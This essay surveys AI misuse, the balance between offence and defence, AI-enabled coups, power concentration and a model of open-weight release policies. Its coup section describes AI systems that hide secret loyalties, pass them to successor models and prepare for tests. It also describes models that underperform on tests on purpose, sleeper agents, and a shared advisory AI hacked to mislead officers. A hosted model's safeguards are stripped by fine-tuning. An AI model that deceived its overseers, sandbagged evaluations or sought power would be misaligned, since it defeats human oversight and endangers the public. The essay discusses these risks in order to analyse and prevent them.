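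There may have been more attempts than these two, including some that nobody discovered. The past may also be a poor guide to the future, because some people with terrible wishes never act on them when success looks impossible. Bostrom points to malicious hacking, which people do for money, politics or curiosity now that it is fairly easy. He accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon, but expects the idea to occur to more people once somebody has done it. So the historical record is a good reason to doubt that *p* is as high as one in a billion today, but a weaker reason to expect it to stay low if AI makes such attacks easy.

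### What happens when both sides invest more

If AI made attackers and defenders better by the same amount, one might expect the balance between them to stay where it was. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that it often would not. In their simplest model of software security, a system contains *N* unknown flaws. An attacker's effort is enough to find *A* of them and the defender's is enough to find *D*, and the two search independently. The defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can therefore expect to be left with

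*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

usable flaws, as long as neither *A* nor *D* exceeds *N*.

Suppose an attacker and a defender search equally hard for flaws in a system that has ten, and the defender repairs the ones it finds. If each finds two, the attacker is left with 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds all ten. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws, and later helps the defender, who has by then repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a large enough defending army leaves no gaps along a border.

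Among other simplifications, the model assumes that programmers introduce no new flaws during the search and that flaws are repaired immediately, though repairs take longer in places such as hospitals. On the other hand, different AI tools may be more likely than different people to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender. They call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

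They also describe conditions that together guarantee the shift towards defence. Attacks on a fully protected point must fail, and a defender who invests enough must be able to protect every point. Until the defender has done so, attackers must be able to exploit the gaps, and the overall result must depend on whether they get through at any point.

Missile defence probably fails the requirement that the defender can eventually protect every point. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its missile, and both sides fire ten, one missile gets through on average. If both fire a thousand, a hundred get through. The defender cannot solve this by adding ever more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. In this case, the attack gets worse as both sides invest more.

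Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for later work, but their conditions help explain why biology worries people more than software does. A software company can copy a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. A vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to each person while the disease continues to spread. Defenders also have no complete list of possible germs to work through. The contrast isn't absolute, since many old machines never receive repairs and a repair can't undo the theft of data. Some biological defences also work against many germs at once, which is the basis of the most developed reply to Bostrom.

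### Defensive technology before the attack

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to change the balance between attack and defence instead of restricting people. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes "decentralised and democratic defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that favour defence, as long as they do not require giving more power to a central authority. He offers this as an alternative to Bostrom's surveillance tags because he thinks central authority is often the source of risk.

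Buterin agrees with Bostrom about part of the problem. Some of Buterin's allies want to spread technology widely, whether it favours attack or defence. He replies that if attack is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent power by offering protection. He thinks wide access is safe only when defence is easy, a much more demanding position than the one OpenAI's founders took.

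*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) gives rough estimates of how much defensive measures could slow an airborne disease. Filtering air and killing germs with ultraviolet light could cut its spread by a factor of four, telling infected people immediately so that they stay at home by a factor of three, and strengthening the immune system of the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could cut spread by a factor of 18. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so this could stop a disease that would otherwise spread to fifteen people from each case. The combined figure assumes that nearly everyone has the equipment and obeys the warnings.

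Like Naam, he expects software defence to win in the end, because developers with strong AI will find a program's flaws before releasing it. He admits this is more optimistic than the usual view among security experts. This view fits the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model but leaves open how long the dangerous early stage would last.

Buterin wrote this second essay about a superintelligent AI that kills humanity, and not all of it applies to human misuse. He argues, for example, that even imperfect defences would discourage the AI, because it could lose its powerful position if an attack partly failed. That would not discourage someone who is ready to die. However, one objection to the essay is weaker when the danger is human. In the discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that Buterin's defences depend on having a friendly superintelligence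 on the human side, and another comment warns that hostile AIs could deliberately make poor defences. If the AIs do what their users want, defenders can at least trust their own.

Time is a bigger problem. Big Think's account of the proposal explains that defences should ideally arrive before the attacks they are meant to stop. Publishing a model takes an afternoon, but putting air filters into most of the world's buildings could take many years. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters by then. But someone could use AI to make a pathogen long before anyone has used it to rebuild the economy.

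Buterin therefore proposes, as a fallback, making people legally liable for damage, including the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, to give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. This would limit AI without monitoring everyone's behaviour, but it would give those bodies great power over the technology, though none of them could keep it running alone.

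It may also be hard to keep the defences decentralised. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that a large group can build everything a small group can, and more. Its example is solar panels, which households can use independently but only large organisations can manufacture. Air filters and vaccines could similarly spread to everyone while their production stayed with a few producers.

### Controlling the physical steps

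A plan for a weapon does not kill anyone until somebody builds the weapon, so it is possible to leave AI widely available and control a physical step that attackers cannot avoid. Bostrom suggests this for DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order. Governments could limit the work to a small number of closely monitored providers instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. He also suggests that suppliers check who their customers are and that some laboratories check the backgrounds of their staff.

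In the worked example, such controls lower *p* without changing *N*. If checks on orders stopped 90 per cent of attempts, and outbreak control stopped 90 per cent of the rest, together they would reach the required 99 per cent. This assumes that attackers who get past the checks are no better than others at defeating outbreak control, but a skilled attacker with good AI might well be better at both. The benefit also depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the physical work. Laboratory experiments with novices can help to measure this.

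This approach requires authority over only one industry and leaves most uses of AI alone, so it concentrates far less power than controlling the AI itself would. It fails if one careless provider accepts orders that the others refuse, or if cheap machines make providers unnecessary. It also doesn't protect against a weapon made from materials that are already widely available, like the one in the glass-and-battery example.

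### Defending against every new weapon

Even if these measures made engineered diseases manageable, superhuman AI might help people invent other weapons. The forum essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* makes this its main objection to Buterin, arguing that a single cheap weapon with no adequate defence would defeat his plan. If defenders held the yearly chance of catastrophe from each of ten unrelated weapons to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe that year would still be almost 10 per cent.

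The essay claims that spending on defence must grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while an attacker can concentrate on the weakest point. It gives the example of an attacker who releases two pandemics at once to overwhelm preparations for one. This shows that attackers have an advantage, but not that defence spending must grow exponentially. An air filter works against many airborne germs, including ones nobody has invented yet, so a new germ doesn't always require a new defence.

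The essay's better examples are weapons that general defences would miss. One is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. According to the essay, outbreak monitoring and antibiotic plans would probably fail against it. Buterin concedes that his biological arguments do not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. He replies that neither could wipe out humanity suddenly and cleanly, and that it is easier to see how both sides could defend against them. That may be a fair answer to the scenario he was criticising, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because a slow and messy attack could still kill millions of people.

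The essay concludes that governments must stop dangerous AI from spreading. It predicts that the United States and China will take over their leading laboratories and prevent anyone else from building comparable systems. Other people could still use AI for medicine and much else, but only after a central authority had restricted its dangerous capabilities. The essay acknowledges that this would concentrate power enormously. Its hope is that a few generous people among the rulers would be enough to give everyone a comfortable life.

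A commenter on the essay replies that many people want power over others more than they want to be generous. The commenter argues that firearms helped bring about democracy by letting peasants kill knights, and that ordinary people will stay free only if they can still threaten the powerful. The commenter concludes that cheap weapons that favour attack are good. But a threat restrains only people who fear retaliation, and spreading such weapons would also arm people who do not. The commenter doubts that a terrorist cell could ever defeat an army, which may be true, but a cell would not have to defeat one to kill a large part of a city's population.

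*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to fight, and finds that easier attack doesn't always leave them worse off. They do best when defence has a strong advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then pay for large armies and fight large wars. When attack has a very strong advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and cheaper. This result depends on states weighing costs against benefits, so it gives little reassurance about a person who wants as much destruction as possible.

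The essay partly acknowledges a difficulty with its own plan. Training an AI of a given ability gets cheaper as methods improve, so enforcement has to be more intrusive the further the technology has spread. Stopping the spread early would avoid some of this, but the governments would still have to stay far ahead to keep everyone else from catching up.

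## How a small group could use AI to take power

A government or company far enough ahead to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI could also use its own AI against them. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen with AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. AI was far from that level when the report came out.

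Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, but mature democracies hardly ever had one. According to the report, this is because soldiers in those countries stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Even a dictator needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, but AI could make them unnecessary.

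### AI that obeys one person

An army that replaces a soldier with a machine loses someone who might have refused an illegal order. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a rival power hurriedly replaces its soldiers with robots. The head of state wants the robots to obey him, which sounds reasonable because he is the lawful commander. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. In some situations the robots would then obey his illegal orders, including ones that helped him stage a coup.

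The army would not have to be fully automated for a coup to succeed. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. After a coup, the new ruler could replace striking workers with AI, and later his own allies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep making new AI workers from it, so that its supporters would always stay loyal.

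Giving the public access to AI would not restore the soldier's power to refuse. A soldier can stop an order because the ruler needs him to carry it out. An excellent AI model may help a citizen show that the order is illegal, warn other people and organise a march, but the robots can carry out the order without her agreement, and the marchers' safety depends on what the robots do. Owning the model's weights would not improve her position, because she still would not command any robots.

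Dispersing authority over military AI would help prevent a coup. Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough of it to stage one. Different officers could each command a small group of robots, or large groups of robots could need several people's approval to act, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also suggests an off-switch that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

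### AI with a secret loyalty

Rules about command do not help if an AI system only pretends to follow them. A secretly loyal system would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, like a human spy. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies the likeliest people to create one, and describes the steps:

1. A chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions.
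2. He tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the one after it.
4. The company's AI eventually designs or runs military systems, which inherit the loyalty.

The army may carefully test what it buys, but by then the company's AI will have had several generations to prepare for the tests.

Researchers had already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but Forethought judged this deception basic and easy to discover. Secretly changing a prominent model would also have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. That obstacle disappears if AI does the work. Detection methods will improve too, so hiding a model's loyalty won't necessarily be easier than finding it. The danger is greatest when one company has much better AI than its auditors.

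Spreading AI production across several developers at a similar level helps here, because they can check one another's systems. An army that buys from several of them is also less likely to lose control of everything at once. But the suppliers must also be independent in the tools they use. If they all design their products with one company's AI, a loyalty hidden in that AI could reach every product. Open weights would let outside researchers look for hidden goals, provided the army uses the published model and not a private variant. Ordinary use reveals much less, since a secretly loyal system can behave normally with nearly all its users.

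### Access that only a few people have

Some plans would not require the army to use AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a model, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. A few people with exclusive access to these copies could use them to secretly design and manufacture weapons, or to plan a more conventional takeover.

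Access to the best AI models could narrow in two ways. The number of leading projects might fall because costs rise, the first company to automate AI research pulls ahead, or a government merges the projects for security. Within each project, fewer employees would need access once AI did the research. Executives could also demand versions without safeguards, and tell a model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

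Wide use can even make a takeover easier if everyone depends on the same producer. In another scenario, most military personnel ask the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers hack it to tell everyone that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Hardly anyone resists, because nobody wants to be on the losing side.

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) tells a similar story about civilians. Two fictional companies want to merge, which would give them 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI systems. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers whether the merger is wise. The advisers are mostly weaker versions of the two companies' own models, and they argue persuasively that it is good for the country.

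Both scenarios are invented and do not show how likely such events are.

Forethought agrees with one part of the case for dispersal. If everyone had the capabilities that help with a coup, a small group would find it hard to take over, because others could keep it in check. But the report does not recommend giving everyone everything. Its proposals depend on the capability:

| Capability | Who should have access |
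| --- | --- |
| Weapons research | A few government bodies that oversee one another, and not the public |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring them; others later |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and outside evaluators |
| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible; otherwise auditors, legislators from several parties, journalists and others |

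Sharing a dangerous capability with more trusted people can greatly reduce the risk of a coup while adding little to the risk from lone attackers. In the earlier example, going from one thousand to two thousand users raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.0001 to 0.0002 per cent. The extra thousand could include enough auditors and political opponents to make a secret plot much harder. However, the calculation assumes the added users are no more dangerous than average.

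### When people's labour loses its value

Ordinary people could also lose power without a coup. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays, argues that states and companies invest in people because they need them. The name refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to become less accountable than those funded by their citizens' taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI did most of the work, a government would lose its selfish reasons to keep people healthy, educated and content.

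People would also lose ways of putting pressure on the powerful. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders of organizations this large have to convince their staff that the work is at least acceptable, but someone with an AI workforce would not have to convince anyone. Strikes would achieve little if nobody needed the strikers' labor, even if elections continued.

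The argument somewhat overstates the role of self-interest. Democracies spend heavily on retired people because they vote and because other people care about them. But that spending depends on votes continuing to matter, and the wealth of a few AI owners could make them matter less.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a simple model of how far apart the owners of different economies might drift. Suppose an economy grows ever faster, so that its size at time *t* is e^(*t*²). A second economy follows exactly the same path but is one unit of time ahead. The leader is then larger by a factor of

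e^((*t*+1)² − *t*²) = e^(2*t*+1).

This is about 20 at *t* = 1 and about 150 at *t* = 2, although the follower is never more than one unit of time behind. Real economies may not grow like this. But if AI does make growth accelerate, several producers that start out comparable may not remain so.

The Intelligence Curse proposes tools that help people work instead of replacing them. A small business, for example, could adapt a model using its own knowledge of local customers. Wide use of such tools helps because employers still have reason to pay workers whom AI makes more productive, but it stops helping once AI does the whole job alone for less money. The essays predicted that this was at least a few years away, but AI agents have since improved faster than the trend behind that estimate. Once AI replaces workers, people would need to own a share of it, or have political authority that they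 secured while others still needed their work.

The essays strongly oppose centralised control, even as a defence against engineered diseases and other catastrophes, because they consider it the most likely way to bring about the curse. They compare it with the Marxist–Leninist promise that a temporary dictatorship would lead to a society without a state. In practice, the dictatorship gave Stalin a stronger state that had no reason to give up power. The essays therefore recommend building defences like Buterin's early, because a disaster, such as an attack by one person, might frighten the public into accepting centralised control.

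### Whether a single project would serve everyone

A company with competitors has to treat its customers reasonably well or lose them, but a single central AI project would have no such incentive to serve everyone. Its leaders might sincerely intend to share power eventually, but they would always have a reason to wait, because waiting would leave them free to share it later, whereas sharing it might be permanent. They would also hear less criticism, since few people criticise someone who controls their future. Even if the leaders remained kind, everyone else would have only the freedoms the leaders chose to allow.

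This is a good argument against a monopoly, but competition protects people only if they have something to offer. If most people lost their income, rival AI companies would compete for the business of governments, other companies and the rich. Competition between projects therefore doesn't solve the problem The Intelligence Curse describes.

The leaders could promise not to abuse their position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could convince rival countries of a similar promise, that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. The paper identifies two difficulties. A penalty that seems large today may seem trivial compared with what the country could gain by breaking its promise once it has that power. The country's intentions may also change, because new people take office or the same people change their minds.

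Both difficulties apply equally to a promise that a company or government makes to its own citizens. Between countries, the suspicion alone is dangerous, because a rival might start a war to stop the United States from getting that far. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more realistic while rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. They also distinguish promises that would hurt whoever broke them from measures that make the feared action very difficult or impossible. For a central AI project, the second kind would mean giving up some control before the project became overwhelmingly powerful.

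### The case for extreme concentration

Some people who worry about AI believe that superhuman AI obeying one person or a small group may be the least bad realistic outcome. They argue that most people are basically good when they feel safe, and that past rulers did so much harm because they were greedy, frightened or badly informed. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber. A Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, and the slaughter of livestock that followed crippled production for years. A ruler with a loyal superhuman AI would not need anyone's labour, fear a rebellion or depend on flatterers. Making everyone rich would cost him almost nothing, and he would have a very long time to reconsider his mistakes.

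The Intelligence Curse starts from the same premise, that the powerful will no longer need other people, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Both arguments are partly right, because a ruler who needs nothing from his subjects has no practical reason to exploit them or to look after them. How he treats them then depends on what he wants.

One reason not to rely on the ruler's goodwill is that, as Hadshar points out, people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits. She accepts that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to torture dissidents, but he could still do it out of spite or fanaticism. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Someone who favors concentrating power could reply that the Khmer Rouge were never secure, and no ruler in history has been secure in the sense the argument requires. Past examples therefore can't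 support the theory, though they can't easily refute it either.

The future ruler would also have to defeat his rivals before he became secure, and that struggle would reward the fear and ruthlessness that security is supposed to remove. Once in power, he could order his AI to flatter him. He might also be wrong to trust it at all. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the Forethought report, argues that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the AI with the takeover and cannot easily use other people to control it.

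The more convincing half of the case is that wide access would not stay stable. A gun gives its owner limited power, but a sufficiently capable AI could help its owner design new weapons and better AI. Whoever attacked first might win permanently. Preventing this would take surveillance as thorough as the kind Bostrom describes, and whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that wide access was meant to prevent. If a leader with much stronger AI kept the peace instead, everyone else's weaker AI would do little to restrain that leader.

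Even so, this is an argument against giving billions of people AI that can design weapons or improve itself without limits, and it does not show that one person is a better guardian than ten institutions that can inspect and block one another. Defenders of concentration reply that a group of near-equals would not last, because the leading project would sabotage the others. That might happen, but a contest for permanent and total power would also give every competitor a strong reason to sabotage the rest. Some of them limit their argument to future AI and accept that spreading today's open models may well make the world safer.

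### Several projects, divided authority and written limits

Some arrangements fall between one ruler and universal access, spreading production or authority among a limited number of people. One is to keep several competing projects. Each could expose or resist another's attempt to take power, and their customers could demand evidence that the AI had no secret loyalties. The projects might still collude, and competition gives them an incentive to neglect safety. Alternatively, one project could train the best models and license many companies to adapt and sell them. Customers could then choose between sellers, but the central project could still refuse a licence or hide a secret loyalty in the original model.

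AI projects can also divide authority internally. Forethought suggests that separate human teams should control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and that several people should review any code used to train a model. Contracts between an AI company and a government could let each side veto especially dangerous uses. Hadshar warns that closer government oversight might prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so, which is a reason to involve legislators, courts and outside auditors as well as the executive.

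Limits written into an AI's instructions are the closest substitute for soldiers who refuse illegal orders. Developers publish documents called model specifications, which describe how an AI system should behave, and train the system to follow them. Forethought wants these documents to require that AI obey the law, refuse to help with coups and never insert secret loyalties into other systems. If training worked reliably, every copy of the model would refuse an illegal order, whereas no human army can guarantee that every soldier would.

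But someone has to decide what the instructions mean in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote the instructions, those people gain enormous power. If it always defers to a court or committee, that body could stage a coup itself. If it relies on its own reading, it may act on an unforeseen loophole. The report finds no complete solution and recommends testing models on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before anyone depends on them.

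A leader could also get around the limits by secretly retraining the model. To make this harder, Forethought proposes taking a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training and storing it in several safe places. Regular checks against the stored fingerprint would reveal any later change. They would not reveal a loyalty inserted during training, so auditors would also need access to the training data and code.

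## A mathematical model of who gains from restriction

Restricting an AI model protects people only if those who would misuse it cannot get something comparable elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service may be able to steal the weights or use a rival's model, while a small hospital that wants to check its own software may have no alternative. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model around this difference. It compares options for releasing an AI system useful to both attackers and defenders, based on whom each option would delay and what that delay would prevent. The inputs are illustrative, so the model cannot settle which policy is best, but it helps show what the answer depends on.

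### Four policies and three groups

A laboratory has already built the AI system and chooses between four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the laboratory keeps the weights and decides who may use the system, usually through hosted access.
- **Defender-first release:** selected defenders get the system immediately, and the laboratory publishes the weights, with safeguards, after a window of τ (tau) years.
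- **Safeguarded open weights:** the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, with few safeguards.

Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute. Opportunists have few resources and mostly misuse AI when it is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who protect systems.

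Commey ranks the policies by their effect on society as a whole. A company could prefer more restriction than that ranking favors, because controlled access protects its subscription income. It could also prefer less, because publishing can win it a larger share of the market while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

### How long each group waits

Under controlled access, the time until a group finds an adequate substitute is random. The model gives each group a yearly rate, λ (lambda), and the average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a rate, λ_S, of 0.95 and wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate, λ_D, of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft and a rival's release, their rates add up.

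The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), where e is about 2.718. This formula assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute next month doesn't depend on how long it has already searched. It also assumes that groups find substitutes independently of one another, which is doubtful because if a rival company publishes a comparable model, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the mathematical model leaves out such shared events.

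*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), a non-mathematical essay, gives some reasons to think that adversaries often wait less than defenders. According to the essay, restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored models. One smuggling network that the US Department of Justice broke up had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips. Most countries also lack the hardware to train leading models. These examples show that determined buyers can get around controls, but not how long it takes them or how long defenders wait.

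### Who gains most from release

Publishing the weights gives everyone access immediately, at least in the basic version of the model. Anyone who would have had a substitute by year *t* anyway is no better off at that point. A group's expected gain from release is therefore the usefulness of the AI to that group, *q*, multiplied by the chance that the group would still have been without it:

gain = *q* × e^(−λ*t*).

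If the AI is equally useful to both groups, releasing it gives a bigger benefit to the group that finds substitutes more slowly. Restriction therefore holds defenders back more than adversaries when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

Commey shows that the same condition applies over the whole future, not only at one date. Let ρ (rho) be the discount rate, which sets how quickly later years lose weight in the calculation. A group's expected time with access, counted in this way, is

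λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)),

which rises as λ rises. With the baseline discount rate of 0.35, sophisticated adversaries would have the capability for 73 per cent of discounted time under controlled access, and defenders for 67 per cent. The assumed advantage is therefore fairly small.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes for the AI at a rate of 1.5 per year and adversaries at a rate of 0.2, and the AI has a usefulness of 1 to both. After a year, release has added e^(−0.2) = 0.819 to the adversaries' expected capability but only e^(−1.5) = 0.223 to the defenders'. Release helps the adversaries about 3.7 times as much because most of the defenders would have found a substitute by then.

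In another example, adversaries get substitutes for the AI faster than defenders do, at a rate of 2 against 0.5. If the AI were equally useful to both, release would help defenders more. If it is five times as useful for attack, release after a year adds 5 × e^(−2) = 0.677 to the adversaries' capability and e^(−0.5) = 0.607 to the defenders'. Release after two years adds 0.09 for adversaries and 0.37 for defenders, since by then nearly all the adversaries would have had a substitute anyway.

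Opportunists can hardly ever find a substitute, so Commey sets their substitution rate close to zero. Releasing the AI therefore gives them almost its full usefulness, so restriction may work against a lone poisoner even when it is useless against a spy agency. Restriction becomes less effective against opportunists once somebody else has published a comparable model, because they can download that one instead.

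### How fast adversaries must be to justify release

In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to adversaries' capability, Commey derives the substitution rate above which open weights do better than controlled access:

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ).

θ (theta) is the yearly disadvantage release would have if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the yearly harm they would do with the AI. If θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.8 and ρ is unchanged, release is better only if they would find one in less than about nine months on average.

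Sometimes no threshold exists. Opportunistic misuse or permanent losses may be so severe that controlled access is better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. The other benefits of release may also be so large that release is better even if those adversaries never find a substitute.

If a hostile state already has a comparable system, controlled access no longer keeps that capability from the state, but may still keep it from defenders. Commey finds that safeguarded open weights are then better if the yearly gain in defence and other benefits, minus the added opportunistic misuse, exceeds ρ times the added permanent loss. Even then, the state's capability is not enough to decide whether everyone should have the system.

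### Whether a head start is long enough

Giving defenders early access protects people only if the defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ (mu) be the yearly rate at which selected defenders finish this work, so that it takes them 1/μ years on average. The chance that they finish in time is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The first part is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute, if there is no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one of these two things happens within the window.

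Suppose defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4) and the window lasts one year. The chance of success is then 0.110. An unlimited window would raise it only to 0.111, because the adversaries are so much faster.

With the baseline inputs, defenders need about five months and adversaries about a year. A six-month window succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, and extending it to 1.72 years raises that to about 72 per cent. Because most of the protection comes early, a laboratory may help defenders more by helping them install repairs faster than by extending the window. However, the formula describes a single typical defender, and attackers can still target organisations that the laboratory did not select.

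### How the model scores each policy

To compare all four policies, Commey adds up the yearly benefits minus the yearly harms, gives later years less weight, and then subtracts any one-time losses:

*W* = ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) [*b* − *h*(Δ) − *m*] d*t* − *I*.

*W* is a policy's welfare score, and the integral adds up all future years. *b* represents benefits such as privacy, competition and control over one's own systems, and *m* represents the harm from opportunistic misuse. *I* is a loss that is permanent, for instance because nobody can recall published weights. Each year of delay also lowers the score of defender-first release.

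The function *h* gives the expected harm from sophisticated adversaries. It depends on the capability gap, Δ (delta), between them and the defenders:

Δ = Δ_0 + *q_S* × *X_S* − (*q_D* + η*n*) × *X_D*.

*X_S* is 1 if the adversaries have the capability and 0 if they do not, and *X_D* is the same for defenders. The product η*n* is the extra protection from having many different defenders. Under safeguarded open weights, the safeguards hinder some legitimate work, so they reduce the defenders' part of the formula by a fraction *f*. Harm *h*(Δ) rises more steeply as the gap Δ widens. At the baseline, *h*(Δ) is ln(1 + e^(1.6Δ))/1.6, where ln is the natural logarithm. Under controlled access, *h*(Δ) is about 1.24 a year when only adversaries have the capability and 0.49 when both sides do.

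| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *q_S*, *q_D* | Usefulness to sophisticated adversaries and to defenders | 1.10, 0.95 |
| Δ_0 | Capability gap before either side has the AI | 0.05 |
| η | Added protection from wide participation by defenders | 0.55 |
| *n* | Reach among defenders | 0.18 controlled, 0.48 during the defender-first window, 1 open |
| *m* | Yearly opportunistic misuse | 0.62 with minimal restrictions, 62% less with safeguards, 96% less under controlled access |
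| *f* | Defensive capability lost to safeguards | 0.13 |
| *b* | Other yearly benefits | 0.08 controlled, 0.17 during the window, 0.34 safeguarded, 0.40 minimally restricted |
| *I* | Permanent loss | 0 controlled, 0.38 safeguarded, 0.52 minimally restricted |
| Delay cost | Cost per year of the defender-first window | 0.10 |

Commey chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data. Some may be optimistic about controlled access. For example, Commey assumes that controlled access prevents 96 per cent of the opportunistic misuse that minimally restricted weights would allow. But Gomes points out that researchers removed a hosted OpenAI model's safeguards by training it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents.

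Defender-first release scores best with the baseline values. In the next table, the scores in the last column are Commey's, and the other columns come from putting the baseline values into the model's formulas.

| Policy | Other benefits | Harm from sophisticated adversaries | Harm from opportunists | Permanent loss and delay | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defender-first release | +0.75 | −1.04 | −0.40 | −0.38 | −1.067 |
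| Safeguarded open weights | +0.97 | −1.03 | −0.67 | −0.38 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | +0.23 | −1.62 | −0.07 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | +1.14 | −0.81 | −1.77 | −0.52 | −1.955 |

The two kinds of harm total about 1.7 under both controlled access and safeguarded open weights. Publishing the weights reduces harm from sophisticated adversaries, because defenders get better tools, but increases harm from opportunistic misuse by about the same amount. Safeguarded open weights score better than controlled access only because of their other benefits. If every policy had the same benefits as controlled access, controlled access would rank first. The baseline therefore does not show that open weights protect people from misuse better than controlled access does.

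The model does give some support to defender-first release, which has the lowest combined harm, about 1.4. The best window for defender-first release is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating that figure as a recommendation, because the model caps the window at two years.

The discount rate of 0.35 also matters, because it makes harm ten years from now count only about 3 per cent as much as harm today. Commey does not vary this rate, so we can infer little from the results about what someone who cares more about the distant future should prefer.

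### What happens when the inputs change

Each policy is best under some conditions. With the other inputs at their baseline values, minimally restricted weights do best when opportunistic misuse is very rare, because safeguards then hinder use while preventing little misuse. Safeguarded weights do best when misuse is moderate, and defender-first release does best when it is higher. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

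Commey also varied thirteen inputs together. He calculated which policy scored best at 2,048 combinations of values spread across chosen ranges, and repeated this with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Best at this share of points, reference ranges | Best at this share of points, wide ranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
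| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Nobody knows how likely each combination is, so a share of 43.6 per cent does not mean that safeguarded open weights have a 43.6 per cent chance of being the right policy. The shares mostly reflect the ranges that Commey picked. Controlled access is best at only 7.7 per cent of points in the narrow ranges, but in the wide ones it is best almost as often as safeguarded open weights.

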